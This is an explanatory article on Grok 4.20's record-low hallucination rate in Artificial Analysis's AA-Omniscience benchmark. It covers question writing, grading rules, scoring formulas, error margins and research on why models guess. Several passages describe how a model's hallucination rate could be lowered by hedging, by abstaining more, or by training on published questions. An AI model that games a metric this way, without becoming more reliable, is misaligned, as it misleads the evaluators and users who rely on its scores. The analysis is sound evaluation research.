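# Grok 4.20's record-low hallucination rate in Artificial Analysis testing

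## What Artificial Analysis reported in March 2026

In March 2026 the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis reported that Grok 4.20, a large language model from Elon Musk's company xAI, had the lowest hallucination rate of any model it had tested. Its rate was 22%, compared with 25% for the previous record holder, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5. The rate is the share of wrong answers among all replies that were not correct. Most of the other replies in that group are admissions that the model does not know the answer. Both figures come from AA-Omniscience, a test of factual recall that the firm launched in November 2025, with 6,000 difficult questions in fields such as law, health and software engineering.

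Artificial Analysis announced the result in a post on X, which Elizabeta Kuzevska, co-founder of the consultancy Revenue Experts AI, quotes in a newsletter. According to the post, when Grok did not know the answer, "it hallucinated an incorrect answer 22% of ...". Grok 4.20's lead over Claude Haiku 4.5 was small, at three to six percentage points depending on which figure for Haiku is used. The March post gives 25%, while the article that launched the test, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* (2025), gives 28% in one place and 26% in another.

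### The firm behind the test

Artificial Analysis, based in San Francisco, calls itself an independent benchmarking company. It measures AI models and the cloud services and chips that run them, and says it has benchmarked more than 500 models. Its founders are Micah Hill-Smith, a former McKinsey consultant, and George Cameron. They began the project in 2023 after Hill-Smith had trouble choosing a model for a legal assistant, according to AI Engineer's profile *Artificial Analysis*. Developers use the company's public leaderboards to compare models on quality, speed and price.

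Artificial Analysis gets its money from investors and paid work. Its backers include Nat Friedman, Daniel Gross, Andrew Ng, Adam D'Angelo of Quora and Clem Delangue of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The job site Standout puts the total raised at $3.5 million, though that figure may not be reliable. The firm also sells advice and custom benchmarks, and AI Engineer lists technology providers among its customers. This gives the firm a commercial reason to stay on good terms with the kinds of companies it ranks. However, outsiders can check a fair amount of this test because the firm has published its method, prompts and 600 of the questions.

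### Hallucination, abstention and the closed book

A language model is a program that has learned from a very large body of text how to continue a piece of writing, one word or word fragment at a time. It stores what it has learned about the world in numerical weights, not in a list of facts, so there is no blank entry where a fact is missing. If a user asks for a date, the model can produce a plausible one whether or not it learned the right one in training. People in the field call a fluent but false answer a hallucination.

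In AA-Omniscience, "hallucination" has a narrower sense. One question from the test, given in *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025), asks which county contained the 79-acre farm at issue in *Loveless v. Diehl*, a 1963 Arkansas Supreme Court case. The correct answer is Faulkner County. A model that answers "Polk County" has hallucinated, while one that says it does not know has abstained. Polk County is also in Arkansas, so nothing in the wrong answer would alert a reader to the error.

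The model has no search engine or documents during the test, so it must answer from what it learned in training. Artificial Analysis instructs it to say so when it doesn't know the answer or needs more context or tools, because that is better than giving a wrong answer. The 22% rate therefore doesn't measure how often Grok 4.20 is wrong when it can search the web or hasn't been told that it may decline to answer.

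Artificial Analysis says models answer questions they don't know the answer to because most tests give a point for a right answer and subtract nothing for a wrong one. On such a test, a guess with a one-in-ten chance of being right earns a tenth of a point on average, while a blank earns nothing, so companies that want high scores have an incentive to train their models to guess. Jackson and colleagues take this explanation from *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, a 2025 paper by Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, which argues that evaluations that reward guessing reinforce overconfidence in the later stages of training. Artificial Analysis tries to change this incentive with AA-Omniscience, whose main score subtracts wrong answers from right ones and counts abstentions as zero.

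### How to read the 22%

Of every 100 questions that Grok 4.20 did not get fully right, it answered 22 incorrectly and abstained on most of the other 78. The test graded the remaining answers as partially correct, meaning accurate but at the wrong level of detail.

The hallucination rate leaves out questions the model got right, so the 22% alone doesn't show how many of its answers were wrong. For example, two models that each face 1,000 questions could both match Grok 4.20's March record of 22%. If one gets 900 right and misses 100, it gives 22 wrong answers. If the other gets 100 right and misses 900, it gives 198 wrong answers, almost two for every right one.

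A 22% hallucination rate also doesn't mean that 78% of the answers were right. In the first results Jackson and colleagues published, Claude Haiku 4.5 had a hallucination rate of 26% but answered only 16% of the questions correctly. Grok 4 and GPT-5 shared the highest accuracy, 39%, but had hallucination rates of 64% and 81%.

Some of the coverage misread the hallucination rate. AIgazine used the 22% to put Grok 4.20 "clearly ahead of its direct competition on accuracy", which the rate does not measure. *Grok 4.20 Full Release* (2026), an article by the web agency Digital Applied, credited the model with the "lowest hallucination rate at 78%", but 78% is the non-hallucination rate, or 100% minus the 22%. The Decoder's *Grok 4.20 trails Gemini and GPT-5.4 by a wide margin* correctly reported that the model was wrong about one time in five when it did not have the answer.

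The phrase "did not know" slightly overstates what was measured, because Artificial Analysis can only grade a model's replies. If Grok 4.20 could have named the right county but declined to answer, that reply also counts among the 78 and lowers the hallucination rate.

### The rest of the announcement

Grok 4.20 was well behind the leaders in general ability. It scored 48 on Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index, while Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 both scored 57. It still scored 6 points higher than Grok 4, according to The Decoder. The index combines ten tests, covering areas such as science questions, coding, long documents and office-style tasks. AA-Omniscience is one of the ten, so the nine-point gap already reflects Grok 4.20's results on it.

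Grok 4.20 took first place on IFBench, which tests whether a model follows precise instructions about the form of its output. It scored 82.9%, 29.2 percentage points higher than Grok 4. This improvement may also have contributed to its record-low hallucination rate. AA-Omniscience begins by telling models to say so if they do not know an answer, and a model that is better at following instructions could be expected to follow that one more often. The announcement does not provide a way to test this idea.

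Artificial Analysis also measured Grok 4.20's output at 265 tokens (words or word fragments) per second, more than twice the speed of Grok 4.1 Fast. *Grok 4.20 Is Here*, a gu-log blog post, reports that running the whole Intelligence Index on the model cost $484, roughly 70% less than on Grok 4, because xAI had cut its prices and the model used fewer tokens. The post also reports uneven results on tasks that involve using tools. The model scored 97% on a simulation of telecom customer support, but it scored about the same as the older Grok 4.1 Fast on GDPval-AA, a test built from real office work.

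### How xAI advertised the result

xAI turned the finding into a slogan. In xAI's *Grok 4.20 (Non-Reasoning)*, a page of its documentation for developers, the company writes that the model "combines the lowest hallucination rate on the market with strict prompt adherence" and promises "consistently precise and truthful responses". Resellers took up the wording. Vercel's *Grok 4.20 Reasoning* repeats it almost unchanged, while Google Cloud's *Grok 4.20* has the milder "extremely low hallucination rates".

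Artificial Analysis had claimed less than that. Its statement covered only the models it had tested, on one closed-book test, and xAI's page mentions neither limit. The 22% rate also belongs to the reasoning variant of Grok 4.20, which works through a problem before it replies, but xAI put the slogan on the page for the variant that answers straight away. In April 2026, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* leaderboard listed a revised Grok 4.20 with the lowest rate, at 17%, followed by the March version at 22% and Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.5-Pro at 25%. Both Grok entries were reasoning variants. A low hallucination rate also doesn't make a model "truthful", because the model can still give many wrong answers, as the hypothetical model with 198 of them shows.

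### More reliable, or more reticent?

A model that declined every question would have a hallucination rate of zero but would be useless. The gu-log post jokes about an employee who never makes mistakes because he never does anything. This is a fair concern about the measure, and later results give it some support. By about September 2026, MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model, had the lowest rate on Artificial Analysis' leaderboard, at 1%. Jackson and colleagues had found that accuracy tends to rise with size, so the model probably achieved that rate much more by declining questions than by knowing the answers. Without a minimum accuracy requirement, the ranking favours models that decline often. Voss (2026), in *Gemini 4 Carbon Hits 4.2% Hallucination Rate*, reported a new low for an unreleased Google model in a comparison limited to models that answered at least 45% of the questions correctly.

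A model's hallucination rate can rise even as the model improves overall. In July 2026 Artificial Analysis (2026) compared xAI's Grok 4.5 with Grok 4.3 and found that accuracy had risen from 35% to 52%, while the hallucination rate had more than doubled, from 25% to 54%. The newer model still had the higher overall score, 26 against 18, because the extra right answers outweighed the extra wrong ones. The fall to 22% in March could therefore mean that Grok 4.20 had become better at distinguishing questions it could answer correctly from those it could not, or only that it declined to answer more often. Its accuracy is also needed to determine which explanation is right.

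It is unclear what caused the change. The 22% score came from the reasoning variant of Grok 4.20. xAI also sells a separate multi-agent variant, in which several copies of the model work on a request in parallel and return one combined answer. Some commentators quickly credited the multi-agent design, and Build Fast with AI called the record "the clearest quantitative signal that the multi-agent peer-review approach is working". This is plausible, since one copy might catch another's fabrication before it reaches the user, but xAI could also have lowered the rate by training a single model to abstain more readily.

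## How AA-Omniscience measures hallucination

For AA-Omniscience, OpenAI's GPT-5 writes the questions, people review and validate them, and another model grades the replies. Choices at each step affect which replies count as hallucinations, and therefore Grok 4.20's 22% hallucination rate.

### Writing the questions

The test covers 42 topics in six domains: business, health, law, software engineering, the humanities and social sciences, and a combined domain of science, engineering and mathematics. Jackson and colleagues chose fields where people increasingly use language models and where the work depends on exact facts. They calculate that the six domains accounted for 44% of US wages in 2024.

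For each topic, Artificial Analysis collects the latest versions of official documentation and other well-recognised publications. An agent, a program that uses GPT-5 to carry out a job in several steps, picks facts from these texts and turns them into questions. Each question should have a single short answer, such as a name, date or number, that only an expert in the field would know.

The agent then checks its draft questions, rewriting some and dropping others. One question, about which case dealt with remoteness of damage in contract law, had many possible answers, so the agent narrowed it to the case that the Privy Council decided in 2020. It dropped a question about when the Python 3.13 documentation was last changed, because the answer depends on one particular page and has nothing to do with knowing Python.

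To keep the test hard, Artificial Analysis also tries each question on models from many leading companies and uses the results to select the final set. This could put those models at a disadvantage, because if a question is kept partly because a certain model failed it, that model will score lower on the finished test than an equally good model not used in the selection. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* warns of a similar problem with Humanity's Last Exam, another test the firm runs. Grok 4.20 came out after the original question set, so the selection can't have lowered its score, but it might have lowered the score of Claude Haiku 4.5, which was already available when the test launched.

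Newer models gain little from more recent training data, because fewer than 2% of the questions depend on facts that first became public in 2025.

### The instruction to admit ignorance

The model answers without search or documents. Artificial Analysis tells it the topic and instructs it to give "JUST the answer (no explanation)" and to say when it doesn't know, because "it is better that you say this than get the wrong answer".

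The instructions don't specify the penalty for a wrong answer or a confidence threshold, meaning the chance of being right above which the model should answer and below which it should abstain. Jackson and colleagues describe the instructions as telling the model to answer only if it is confident, but their published prompt doesn't mention confidence. When the model answers and when it abstains therefore depends on how its developer trained and configured it. For this reason alone, two models with the same factual knowledge can have very different hallucination rates.

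### The four grades

A grading model compares each reply with a reference answer. It sees the question, the reference answer and the reply, but not the name of the model that wrote the reply. One published question asks for the higher heating value of coal coke made from bituminous coal, which is a measure of the heat the fuel gives off when it burns. The answer should be in million Btu per short ton, to one decimal place. Jackson and colleagues give a sample reply for each of the four grades:

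| Grade | Sample reply | Symbol | Points in the Omniscience Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 24.8 | c | +1 |
| Partially correct | 25 | p | 0 |
| Incorrect | 28.0 | i | −1 |
| Not attempted | Not certain of the value without checking a source | a | 0 |

The reply "25" is accurate but lacks the required decimal place. The reply "28.0" is correctly formatted but wrong, and is the only one of the four that counts as a hallucination.

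The grader's instructions include an example of a reply that is harder to classify. The question asks who first proposed the "fake barns" thought experiment in philosophy, in which someone sees a real barn in an area full of barn façades. The reference answer is Carl Ginet. In the sample reply, the model says it doesn't know, but that it could have been Alvin Goldman or Carl Ginet. The grader must mark this "not attempted" rather than correct, even though it includes the right name, because the model has said it doesn't know.

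Under the same rule, a wrong answer doesn't count as a hallucination if the model hedges. Replying "Alvin Goldman" would be a hallucination, but replying "I don't know, but it might have been Alvin Goldman" would be an abstention. A developer could therefore lower a model's hallucination rate by training it to express uncertainty more openly, without changing its knowledge or the names it produces. The added hedging would be useful to readers, who would know to check the name, but the rule means that the rate partly measures how a model words its replies.

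In other places the grading is strict. One sample question asks which version of NumPy, a numerical software library, introduced a certain feature. The reference answer is 1.5.0 and the sample reply is 1.5. The grader must mark the reply incorrect, even though the grading instructions describe it as "correct but incomplete". Version and section numbers have to match exactly. Answers to questions about software and law often depend on such numbers, so some of the replies behind the 22% may be near misses like this one rather than inventions.

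The grader's instructions also conflict in at least one place. They require a numerical answer to match the reference answer to its last significant figure, yet one of their examples accepts a height of 1.75 metres when the reference is 1.73. Two grading models could reasonably grade such an answer differently.

### The three formulas

Once the grader has finished, Artificial Analysis counts the replies with each grade and calculates three figures from the counts. With c for correct, p for partially correct, i for incorrect and a for not attempted, they are:

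Accuracy = c / (c + p + i + a)

Hallucination rate = i / (p + i + a)

Omniscience Index = 100 × (c − i) / (c + p + i + a)

Suppose a model is asked 1,000 questions. It gets 300 right, 20 partially right and 154 wrong, and abstains on the other 526. Its accuracy is 300 / 1,000, or 30%. Its hallucination rate is 154 / (20 + 154 + 526), which is 154 / 700, or 22%. Its Omniscience Index is 100 × (300 − 154) / 1,000, or 14.6.

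Partially correct replies count in the denominator of the hallucination rate but not in the numerator, so they lower the rate just as abstentions do. If a stricter grader had marked the invented model's 20 partially correct replies wrong, its rate would have been 174 / 700, or 24.9%. Grading 2% of the replies differently would therefore have raised the rate by almost three points, which is about as large as Grok 4.20's lead over Claude Haiku 4.5.

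The index is based on a 2024 paper, *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models*, in which Wei and colleagues suggested averaging a score of 1 for a right answer, 0 for an abstention and a penalty for a wrong answer. Jackson and colleagues set the penalty equal to the reward, so a model scores above zero only if it gives more right answers than wrong ones. Artificial Analysis currently gives accuracy a weight of 10% and the non-hallucination rate a weight of 5% in its broader Intelligence Index.

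*AA-Omniscience v1.1*, Artificial Analysis' current results page, treats every wrong answer in the hallucination rate as a case where the model "should have refused" or said that it didn't know. This is too harsh on some wrong answers. A model that answers only when it has a 90% chance of being right will still be wrong one time in ten. Each of those errors raises its hallucination rate, though few people would say that it should have declined to answer.

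### How precise is the 22%?

Artificial Analysis runs the full question set once for each model. A second run would give slightly different results, because the firm normally tests reasoning models at a temperature of 0.6, which leaves some randomness in the choice of words. To measure this variation, Jackson and colleagues tested a sample of models ten times each. Every model's ten Omniscience Index scores had a standard deviation below 0.005.

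The spread of 0.005 across the ten runs only makes sense on a scale from −1 to 1. It equals half a point on the usual scale from −100 to 100. On the usual scale, changing one wrong answer to an abstention moves the index by about 0.017 points, so a spread of 0.005 would mean that the runs hardly ever differed by even one answer. Half a point equals 30 such changes out of 6,000 answers, which would lower Grok 4.20's hallucination rate by about 0.7 percentage points.

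The choice of questions adds more uncertainty, since another 6,000 questions of the same kind would have given Grok 4.20 a somewhat different rate. Grok 4.20 failed to get roughly 4,300 of the questions fully right. For a rate of 22% among 4,300 replies, the standard error is the square root of 0.22 × 0.78 / 4,300, or about 0.63 percentage points. Multiplying by 1.96 gives a 95% margin of about 1.2 points either way, so the rate on such questions probably lies between 20.8% and 23.2%. This margin already includes the chance variation between runs.

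Claude Haiku 4.5 has a similar margin of error. In data from early March 2026, before Grok 4.20 joined the leaderboard, Jackson and colleagues list its unrounded rate as 24.7%, or 1,280 wrong answers among 5,180 replies that were not correct. The gap between the two models is therefore about 2.7 points, with a margin of error of about 1.7 points after combining the uncertainty of both rates. Even if Grok 4.20's unrounded rate was as high as 22.5%, the gap would be 2.2 points, still larger than the margin. This calculation simplifies by treating the two sets of replies as independent, although both models faced the same questions, but Grok 4.20's lead is probably too large to be due to chance.

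Haiku's rate appears as both 25% and 26% because the leaderboard lists two variants of the model. The non-reasoning variant has a rate of 24.7%, and the reasoning variant has a rate of 26.2%. The launch article's 28% matches neither and may come from an earlier run. Grok 4.20's 22% belongs to a reasoning variant, so the fairest comparison is with Haiku's reasoning variant, which gives Grok a lead of about four points.

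The leaderboard page from early March also contains an error that, if taken as correct, would mean Grok 4.20 never held the record. Its summary lists Claude 4.1 Opus and Claude 4 Opus as having the lowest hallucination rates, both at 0%. The zeros are almost certainly missing values, because neither model appears in the page's hallucination-rate data and the launch article had put Claude 4.1 Opus at 48%.

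### A change of grader

Artificial Analysis probably changed its grader shortly before it tested Grok 4.20, and a margin of error doesn't cover such a change. The original grader was a preview version of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. Jackson and colleagues picked it because it agreed with human graders more closely than GPT-5 and two other models did. A reply in *Issue with gemini-2.5-flash-preview-09-2025*, a thread on Google's developer forum, gives 17 February as the date Google shut that version down. Artificial Analysis says it switched to Gemini 3 Flash Preview after Google withdrew the old model. The newer model therefore probably graded Grok 4.20's replies in March.

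This would be a problem if the old grader had marked Haiku's replies and the new one Grok's. But Artificial Analysis seems to have updated its older results too. Between November 2025 and early March 2026, the accuracy it listed for both Grok 4 and GPT-5 rose from 39% to 41%. A new grader applied to all models would explain this, but so could corrections to the questions or fresh runs. Grok 4's hallucination rate stayed at 64%, and GPT-5's rose from 81% to 82%. Shifts of this size would not have erased Grok 4.20's lead.

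Artificial Analysis (2026) changed the grader again in August 2026, from Gemini 3 Flash Preview to OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, again citing strong agreement with human judgment. Most models' scores on the Intelligence Index changed by less than a point. This is only weak evidence that the choice of grader has little effect on AA-Omniscience, because that test is a small part of the index and the firm updated the grading of three other tests on the same day.

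### Weaknesses of the questions and the grading

Jackson and colleagues acknowledge that using GPT-5 to write the questions could favour OpenAI's models, because the wording might be more familiar to them. They suggest using several companies' models in a future version. The first results show no obvious advantage for OpenAI, since GPT-5 had a hallucination rate of 81% and Claude 4.1 Opus had the highest index. This bias also matters little for the March record, because neither Grok 4.20 nor Claude Haiku 4.5 comes from OpenAI.

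Using a model as the grader is less risky here than it would be for essays. The grader compares a reply, usually a few words long, with a reference answer, so its own taste and knowledge matter little. But Jackson and colleagues report only that the grader, Gemini 2.5 Flash, agreed with people better than the alternatives did, not how often it was wrong. Even a small error rate matters when the gap between two models is small. Grok 4.20 gave roughly 4,300 replies that were not correct, and if the grader wrongly marked 43 of them as abstentions, the model's hallucination rate would fall by about one percentage point.

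All the questions are in English, and many of the sources come from English-speaking countries such as the United States and the United Kingdom. Jackson and colleagues accept that the results may not carry over to other languages and cultures. For example, a model that declines to answer when it lacks information about an Arkansas court case could still guess when asked about a Brazilian one.

Some of the original questions were ambiguous or had errors, as Artificial Analysis confirmed when it revised them in October 2026. A wrong reference answer penalizes models that answer the question but not those that abstain. If 100 of the 6,000 reference answers were wrong and Grok 4.20 gave the true answer to half of those questions, the grader would have counted 50 right answers as hallucinations. Without them, its rate would be 896 / 4,250, or about 21%. Such errors would have raised Claude Haiku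 4.5's rate too, so they are more likely to distort the models' rates than their ranking.

Jackson and colleagues published 600 of the questions to help AI companies build more reliable models, so training on them would have been roughly the intended use. But those questions also made up 10% of the scored test in its original version, so a model trained on them could have learned some of the answers, or learned when the grader accepts a reply as an abstention. There is no evidence that this happened with xAI's model. Artificial Analysis kept the other 90% private to limit this kind of gain.

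### What version 1.1 changed

In October 2026 Artificial Analysis replaced the question set. Version 1.1 has 3,000 questions on the same 42 topics. The firm removed all 600 published questions and those that had become too easy to separate the models. It also added questions and revised ones that were ambiguous or had errors. It renamed the Omniscience Index the Net Score but kept the same scale and treatment of wrong answers and abstentions.

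Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that models scored 2 points lower on average on the new version, with a median drop of 0.6 points. The average drop is larger because some models fell much further than the rest. Most models lost points because the new version left out the easy questions.

These figures are for the Net Score, and the hallucination rate may not have moved in the same way. Strong models nearly always answer saturated questions correctly, so those questions seldom count toward their hallucination rate, and removing them changes it little. New and corrected questions could change the rate more. Artificial Analysis warns that scores from the two versions are not directly comparable. By late 2026 the lowest rate on version 1.1 was 4%, for Google's Gemini 4 Argon. Part of the gap between that and Grok 4.20's 22% could come from the change in questions.

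The smaller set has half as many questions, which also widens the margins of error by about 40%. A rate of 22% would have a margin of about 1.8 points instead of 1.2. The margin on the 2.7-point gap between Grok 4.20 and Claude Haiku 4.5 would be about 2.4 points, so the gap would only just exceed it.

Artificial Analysis published a new sample of questions with version 1.1 and compared 86 models' Net Scores on the public and private questions. The correlation was 0.991, where 1 is a perfect correlation. Public scores were 0.2 points lower on average, so models did not generally do better on the public questions. Outside researchers can therefore use the public questions to get a good estimate of a model's overall score.

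The comparison is less useful as a check for cheating, because Artificial Analysis made it when it launched the new version, before companies could train on the new public sample. If models later start doing better on the public questions than on the private ones, that would be a sign that companies had trained on the public questions.

### What a closed-book test leaves out

Artificial Analysis has a reasonable case for testing models without search. A model needs some knowledge to search well. Jackson and colleagues give the example of a user who asks about "MCP", short for Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting AI models to other software. A model that doesn't recognise the abbreviation might search for "Multi Client Persistence" and find nothing useful. A model that can't tell what it knows may also skip necessary searches or waste time on unnecessary ones.

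AA-Omniscience is a closed-book test, so its hallucination rate doesn't show how a model behaves when it has search results. A model that readily abstains in this test might still misread a page, trust a bad source or add details that the page doesn't contain. Measuring those errors requires tests that supply search or documents.

AA-Omniscience also provides little evidence about hallucination in long answers. Each reply should contain a single fact, so a model can avoid error by declining the whole question. In a summary of a legal dispute with 30 factual claims, a model might have reliable information for only 25. It would have to identify the other five as it writes and omit or flag them, which the test doesn't measure.

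The questions are also harder than most of what people ask. Jackson and colleagues warn that their groupings of models by reliability may not hold for easier or harder questions. On easy questions, a model gets most answers right, so its hallucination rate is based on a small number of unusual failures.

Most people who use a chatbot don't tell it that it may decline to answer. Without that instruction, some models may abstain almost as often, while others may go back to guessing, and the published rates don't show which models would do which. Artificial Analysis could find out by running the same questions without it.

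## What the arithmetic says about abstaining and accuracy

When a model is unsure of an answer, it can guess or abstain. The choice that scores better depends on how likely the model is to be right and on the penalty for a wrong answer.

### When answering pays

Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one costs L points and an abstention earns nothing. A model with a probability q of being right can expect q − L(1 − q) points if it answers. That beats the zero for abstaining when:

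q > L / (1 + L)

The right-hand side is the confidence threshold. If there is no penalty for wrong answers, the threshold is zero and even a wild guess is worth making. A penalty of 0.5 raises it to one third, and a penalty of 1, as in the Omniscience Index, raises it to one half. For abstaining to be the better choice at any confidence below 90%, the penalty would have to be 9.

The idea is much older than language models. *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (2026) traces it to C. K. Chow, who in 1970 worked out when a program that sorts items into categories should reject a case instead of risking a mistake. Exam boards have also used it by taking marks off for wrong answers, including in India's JEE and earlier versions of the American SAT, according to *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025).

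The rule works well only if the model is calibrated, meaning that its confidence matches how often it is right. For example, about 60% of the answers to which it assigns 60% confidence should be correct.

### One model, five hallucination rates

A hypothetical calibrated model is given 100 questions. Its confidence in its answer is 95% on 20 of them, 60% on another 20, 30% on another 20 and 5% on the last 40. If it answers everything, the expected number of right answers is 19 + 12 + 6 + 2 = 39. The table shows how the results change as it abstains on more questions. The error share is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of answers given.

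| Questions it answers | Right | Wrong | Abstentions | Hallucination rate | Error share | Omniscience Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 39 | 61 | 0 | 100% | 61% | −22 |
| Above 25% confidence | 37 | 23 | 40 | 37% | 38% | 14 |
| Above 50% confidence | 31 | 9 | 60 | 13% | 22.5% | 22 |
| Above 90% confidence | 19 | 1 | 80 | 1% | 5% | 18 |
| None | 0 | 0 | 100 | 0% | none given | 0 |

The model's knowledge is the same in every row, yet its hallucination rate ranges from 100% down to zero. The index peaks at a threshold of 50%, consistent with the rule for a penalty of 1. If the model raises its threshold from 50% to 90%, it withholds 20 answers, 12 of which would have been right. Its hallucination rate falls from 13% to 1%, but its index also drops by four points. The model with the lowest hallucination rate therefore does not necessarily score highest on the index, which is Artificial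 Analysis's own main score.

Overconfidence would lower the model's index even with the right threshold. Suppose its confidence on the second group is 60% but its accuracy is only 40%. With a threshold of 50%, it still answers those questions, but now gets 8 right and 12 wrong, and its index falls from 22 to 14.

A simple identity links the three published scores. Write accuracy as A and the hallucination rate as H, both as fractions. The model fails to get 1 − A of the questions right, and it answers a fraction H of those wrongly, so wrong answers make up H(1 − A) of the whole test. Therefore:

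Omniscience Index = 100 × [A − H(1 − A)]

For the 25% threshold, this gives 100 × (0.37 − 0.365 × 0.63), or 14. Cutting the hallucination rate by ten percentage points raises the index by eight points for a model with 20% accuracy but by only four points for a model with 60% accuracy, because the more accurate model has fewer questions left to get wrong.

### Why models learn to guess

Kalai, Nachum and two co-authors (three at OpenAI, one at Georgia Tech) explain hallucination in two stages. In the first, pretraining, a model learns to imitate a huge body of text. They prove that this would produce some false statements even if the text had no errors. To do so, they compare writing a true statement with the easier task of judging whether a given statement is valid. Apart from some correction terms, a model's rate of false output must be at least twice its error rate at judging validity.

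The errors should fall mostly on facts that follow no pattern. A model can learn spelling from many examples, but it can't work out a stranger's birthday from other birthdays. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, a pretrained model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. Many AA-Omniscience questions, such as the one about the Arkansas farm, are probably also about facts that follow no pattern.

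Later training could teach the model to abstain when it is uncertain, but tests that score only accuracy discourage this. Kalai and colleagues prove that abstaining is never the best choice under such grading, whatever probabilities the model assigns to the possible answers. In the 100-question example, a leaderboard based on accuracy would rank the version that answers everything, with 39 right and 61 wrong, above the version with 31 right and 9 wrong.

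Kalai and colleagues looked at ten influential benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, gave partial credit at best. They doubt that extra hallucination tests will change much while developers compete on these benchmarks, so they propose changing the main benchmarks instead. Each question would state the penalty for a wrong answer and tell the model to answer only if its confidence is above the matching threshold. They point out that without a stated threshold, no single model will be best for everyone unless it is always right. This applies to AA-Omniscience, whose instructions don't state a threshold.

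### What happened when models knew the penalty

*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, *Nature*, April 2026), a later version of the paper, tests the proposal using SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. Without any instruction about scoring, OpenAI's GPT-5-mini got 16.0% right and 20.8% wrong, and declined the rest. OpenAI's older o4-mini got 20.6% right and 76.8% wrong. It scores higher on accuracy alone, despite giving almost four times as many wrong answers.

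The researchers then told both models that only correct answers would count and that they should make their best guess. GPT-5-mini now got 21.8% right and 76.7% wrong, and overtook o4-mini. By Artificial Analysis's formula, this one added instruction would have raised GPT-5-mini's hallucination rate from about 25% to 98%. The extra guesses were right only about 9% of the time, compared with 43% for its earlier answers, so it had been fairly good at choosing which questions to decline.

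Kalai and colleagues also tried a way to reduce hallucination on four larger models, including xAI's Grok 4. The model answers each question twice, independently, and abstains if it judges that the two answers disagree. When the question didn't state a scoring rule, this check lowered Grok 4's accuracy from 49% to 36% but raised its score, with a penalty of 1 for each wrong answer, from 2 to 21 on the index's scale. These figures imply that wrong answers fell from 47% of questions to 15%, which would cut the hallucination rate from about 92% to 23%.

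Stating a scoring rule in the question worked about as well. With a rule equivalent to a penalty of 1, Grok 4 scored 22 without a second answer to compare. Using both methods raised the score to 26. Grok 4 is an older model and this was a different test, so we can't tell from these figures what happened with Grok 4.20. But they make it harder to infer the method from the result, since checking answers against each other and abstaining more readily can produce nearly the same score.

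The four models were also overconfident when the penalty for a wrong answer was high. With penalties of 3 and 9, each model scored below zero even though the question stated the rule. Each would have scored higher by declining every question.

### Objections to the incentive account

*Incentives or Ontology?* (2025), a direct rebuttal of the 2025 paper, argues that better scoring can't solve the problem because a language model isn't grounded in facts: "Incentives shape behavior, but they do not provide grounding." A model can't respond sensibly to a reward for admitting ignorance unless it can detect that a fact is missing.

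The objection is right that scoring can't supply missing knowledge, but wrong that Kalai and colleagues blame only incentives. They trace the original errors to pretraining. The claim that models can't detect gaps in their knowledge is also too strong. GPT-5-mini's withheld guesses were right far less often than the answers it volunteered, which would be unlikely if it had no usable signal of its own uncertainty.

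*The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) describes a proof by Xu and colleagues that hallucination can't be eliminated, because no language model can match the truth on every possible input. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a summary of the 2025 paper for general readers, says hallucination isn't inevitable, because a model can abstain when it is uncertain. The two claims seem compatible, since Xu and colleagues count any mismatch with the correct output as a hallucination, which would appear to include an honest "I don't know."

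A stronger criticism is that Kalai and colleagues name two causes of hallucination, a model's inability to recall a fact and its incentive to answer anyway, without measuring them separately, as *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) notes. The *Nature* experiments show that models respond to a stated penalty, but they don't show how much of today's hallucination came from developers chasing accuracy scores. Human raters' preferences in later training, which *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* lists as a separate source, could also have contributed.

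Kalai and colleagues concede that their remedy is somewhat artificial, because people rarely tell a chatbot how confident it should be before answering. They also consider a penalty of 1 unsuitable for some uses, though arguably better than none. Inventing the weight limit of a lift, for example, does more harm than misreading an acronym.

### The error share and the hallucination rate

A user who relies on a model's answers mostly wants to know how many of them are wrong, which is the error share. Artificial Analysis doesn't headline this figure, but anyone can estimate it from the other two. With E as the error share, and leaving aside the small number of partially correct replies:

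E = H(1 − A) / [A + H(1 − A)]

The hallucination rate can change while the error share stays the same. If the model that answers above 50% confidence, with 31 right and 9 wrong, declined half of those 40 answers at random, it would average 15.5 right and 4.5 wrong. Its error share would still be 22.5%, but its hallucination rate would fall from 13% to 5%. Its remaining answers would be no more likely to be right than before, and it would give only half as many correct answers on average.

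A model that knows more can have a higher hallucination rate. If a larger model answered 80 of the 100 questions and got 62 right and 18 wrong, its error share would again be 22.5%, but its hallucination rate would be 18 / 38, or 47%. A reader who looked only at the hallucination rate would think the larger model much less reliable, even though the same share of its answers are wrong and it gives twice as many correct ones.

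This happens because the denominator excludes correct answers. Suppose the model with 31 right and 9 wrong starts correctly answering ten questions it used to decline. It makes no new mistakes, but its hallucination rate rises from 9 / 69 to 9 / 59, or from 13% to 15%. Under Artificial Analysis's formula, a model therefore gets a slightly lower rate by abstaining on a question than by answering it correctly, provided it makes any mistakes.

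*Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* (2026) makes the similar general point that accuracy treats an abstention like a wrong answer, while a hallucination rate treats it like a right one. This is true of a hallucination rate calculated over all questions. Artificial Analysis leaves out the right answers, so replacing a wrong answer with an abstention lowers its rate slightly more than replacing it with a right one.

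### A higher threshold or better self-knowledge?

A model can lower its hallucination rate by raising its threshold for answering or by getting better at telling what it knows from what it doesn't. Researchers separate the two with a risk-coverage curve, which plots risk against coverage as the threshold changes. *Knowing When Not to Answer* (2026) defines coverage as the fraction of questions a model answers and risk as the fraction of those answers that are wrong, or the error share.

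For the model in the example, risk, the share of its answers that are wrong, rises with coverage. Risk is 5% at 20% coverage, when the model answers only what it is almost certain of. It is 22.5% at 40% coverage, 38% at 60% and 61% when the model answers everything. A developer who changes only the threshold moves the model along this curve, and a stricter threshold produces fewer but more reliable answers.

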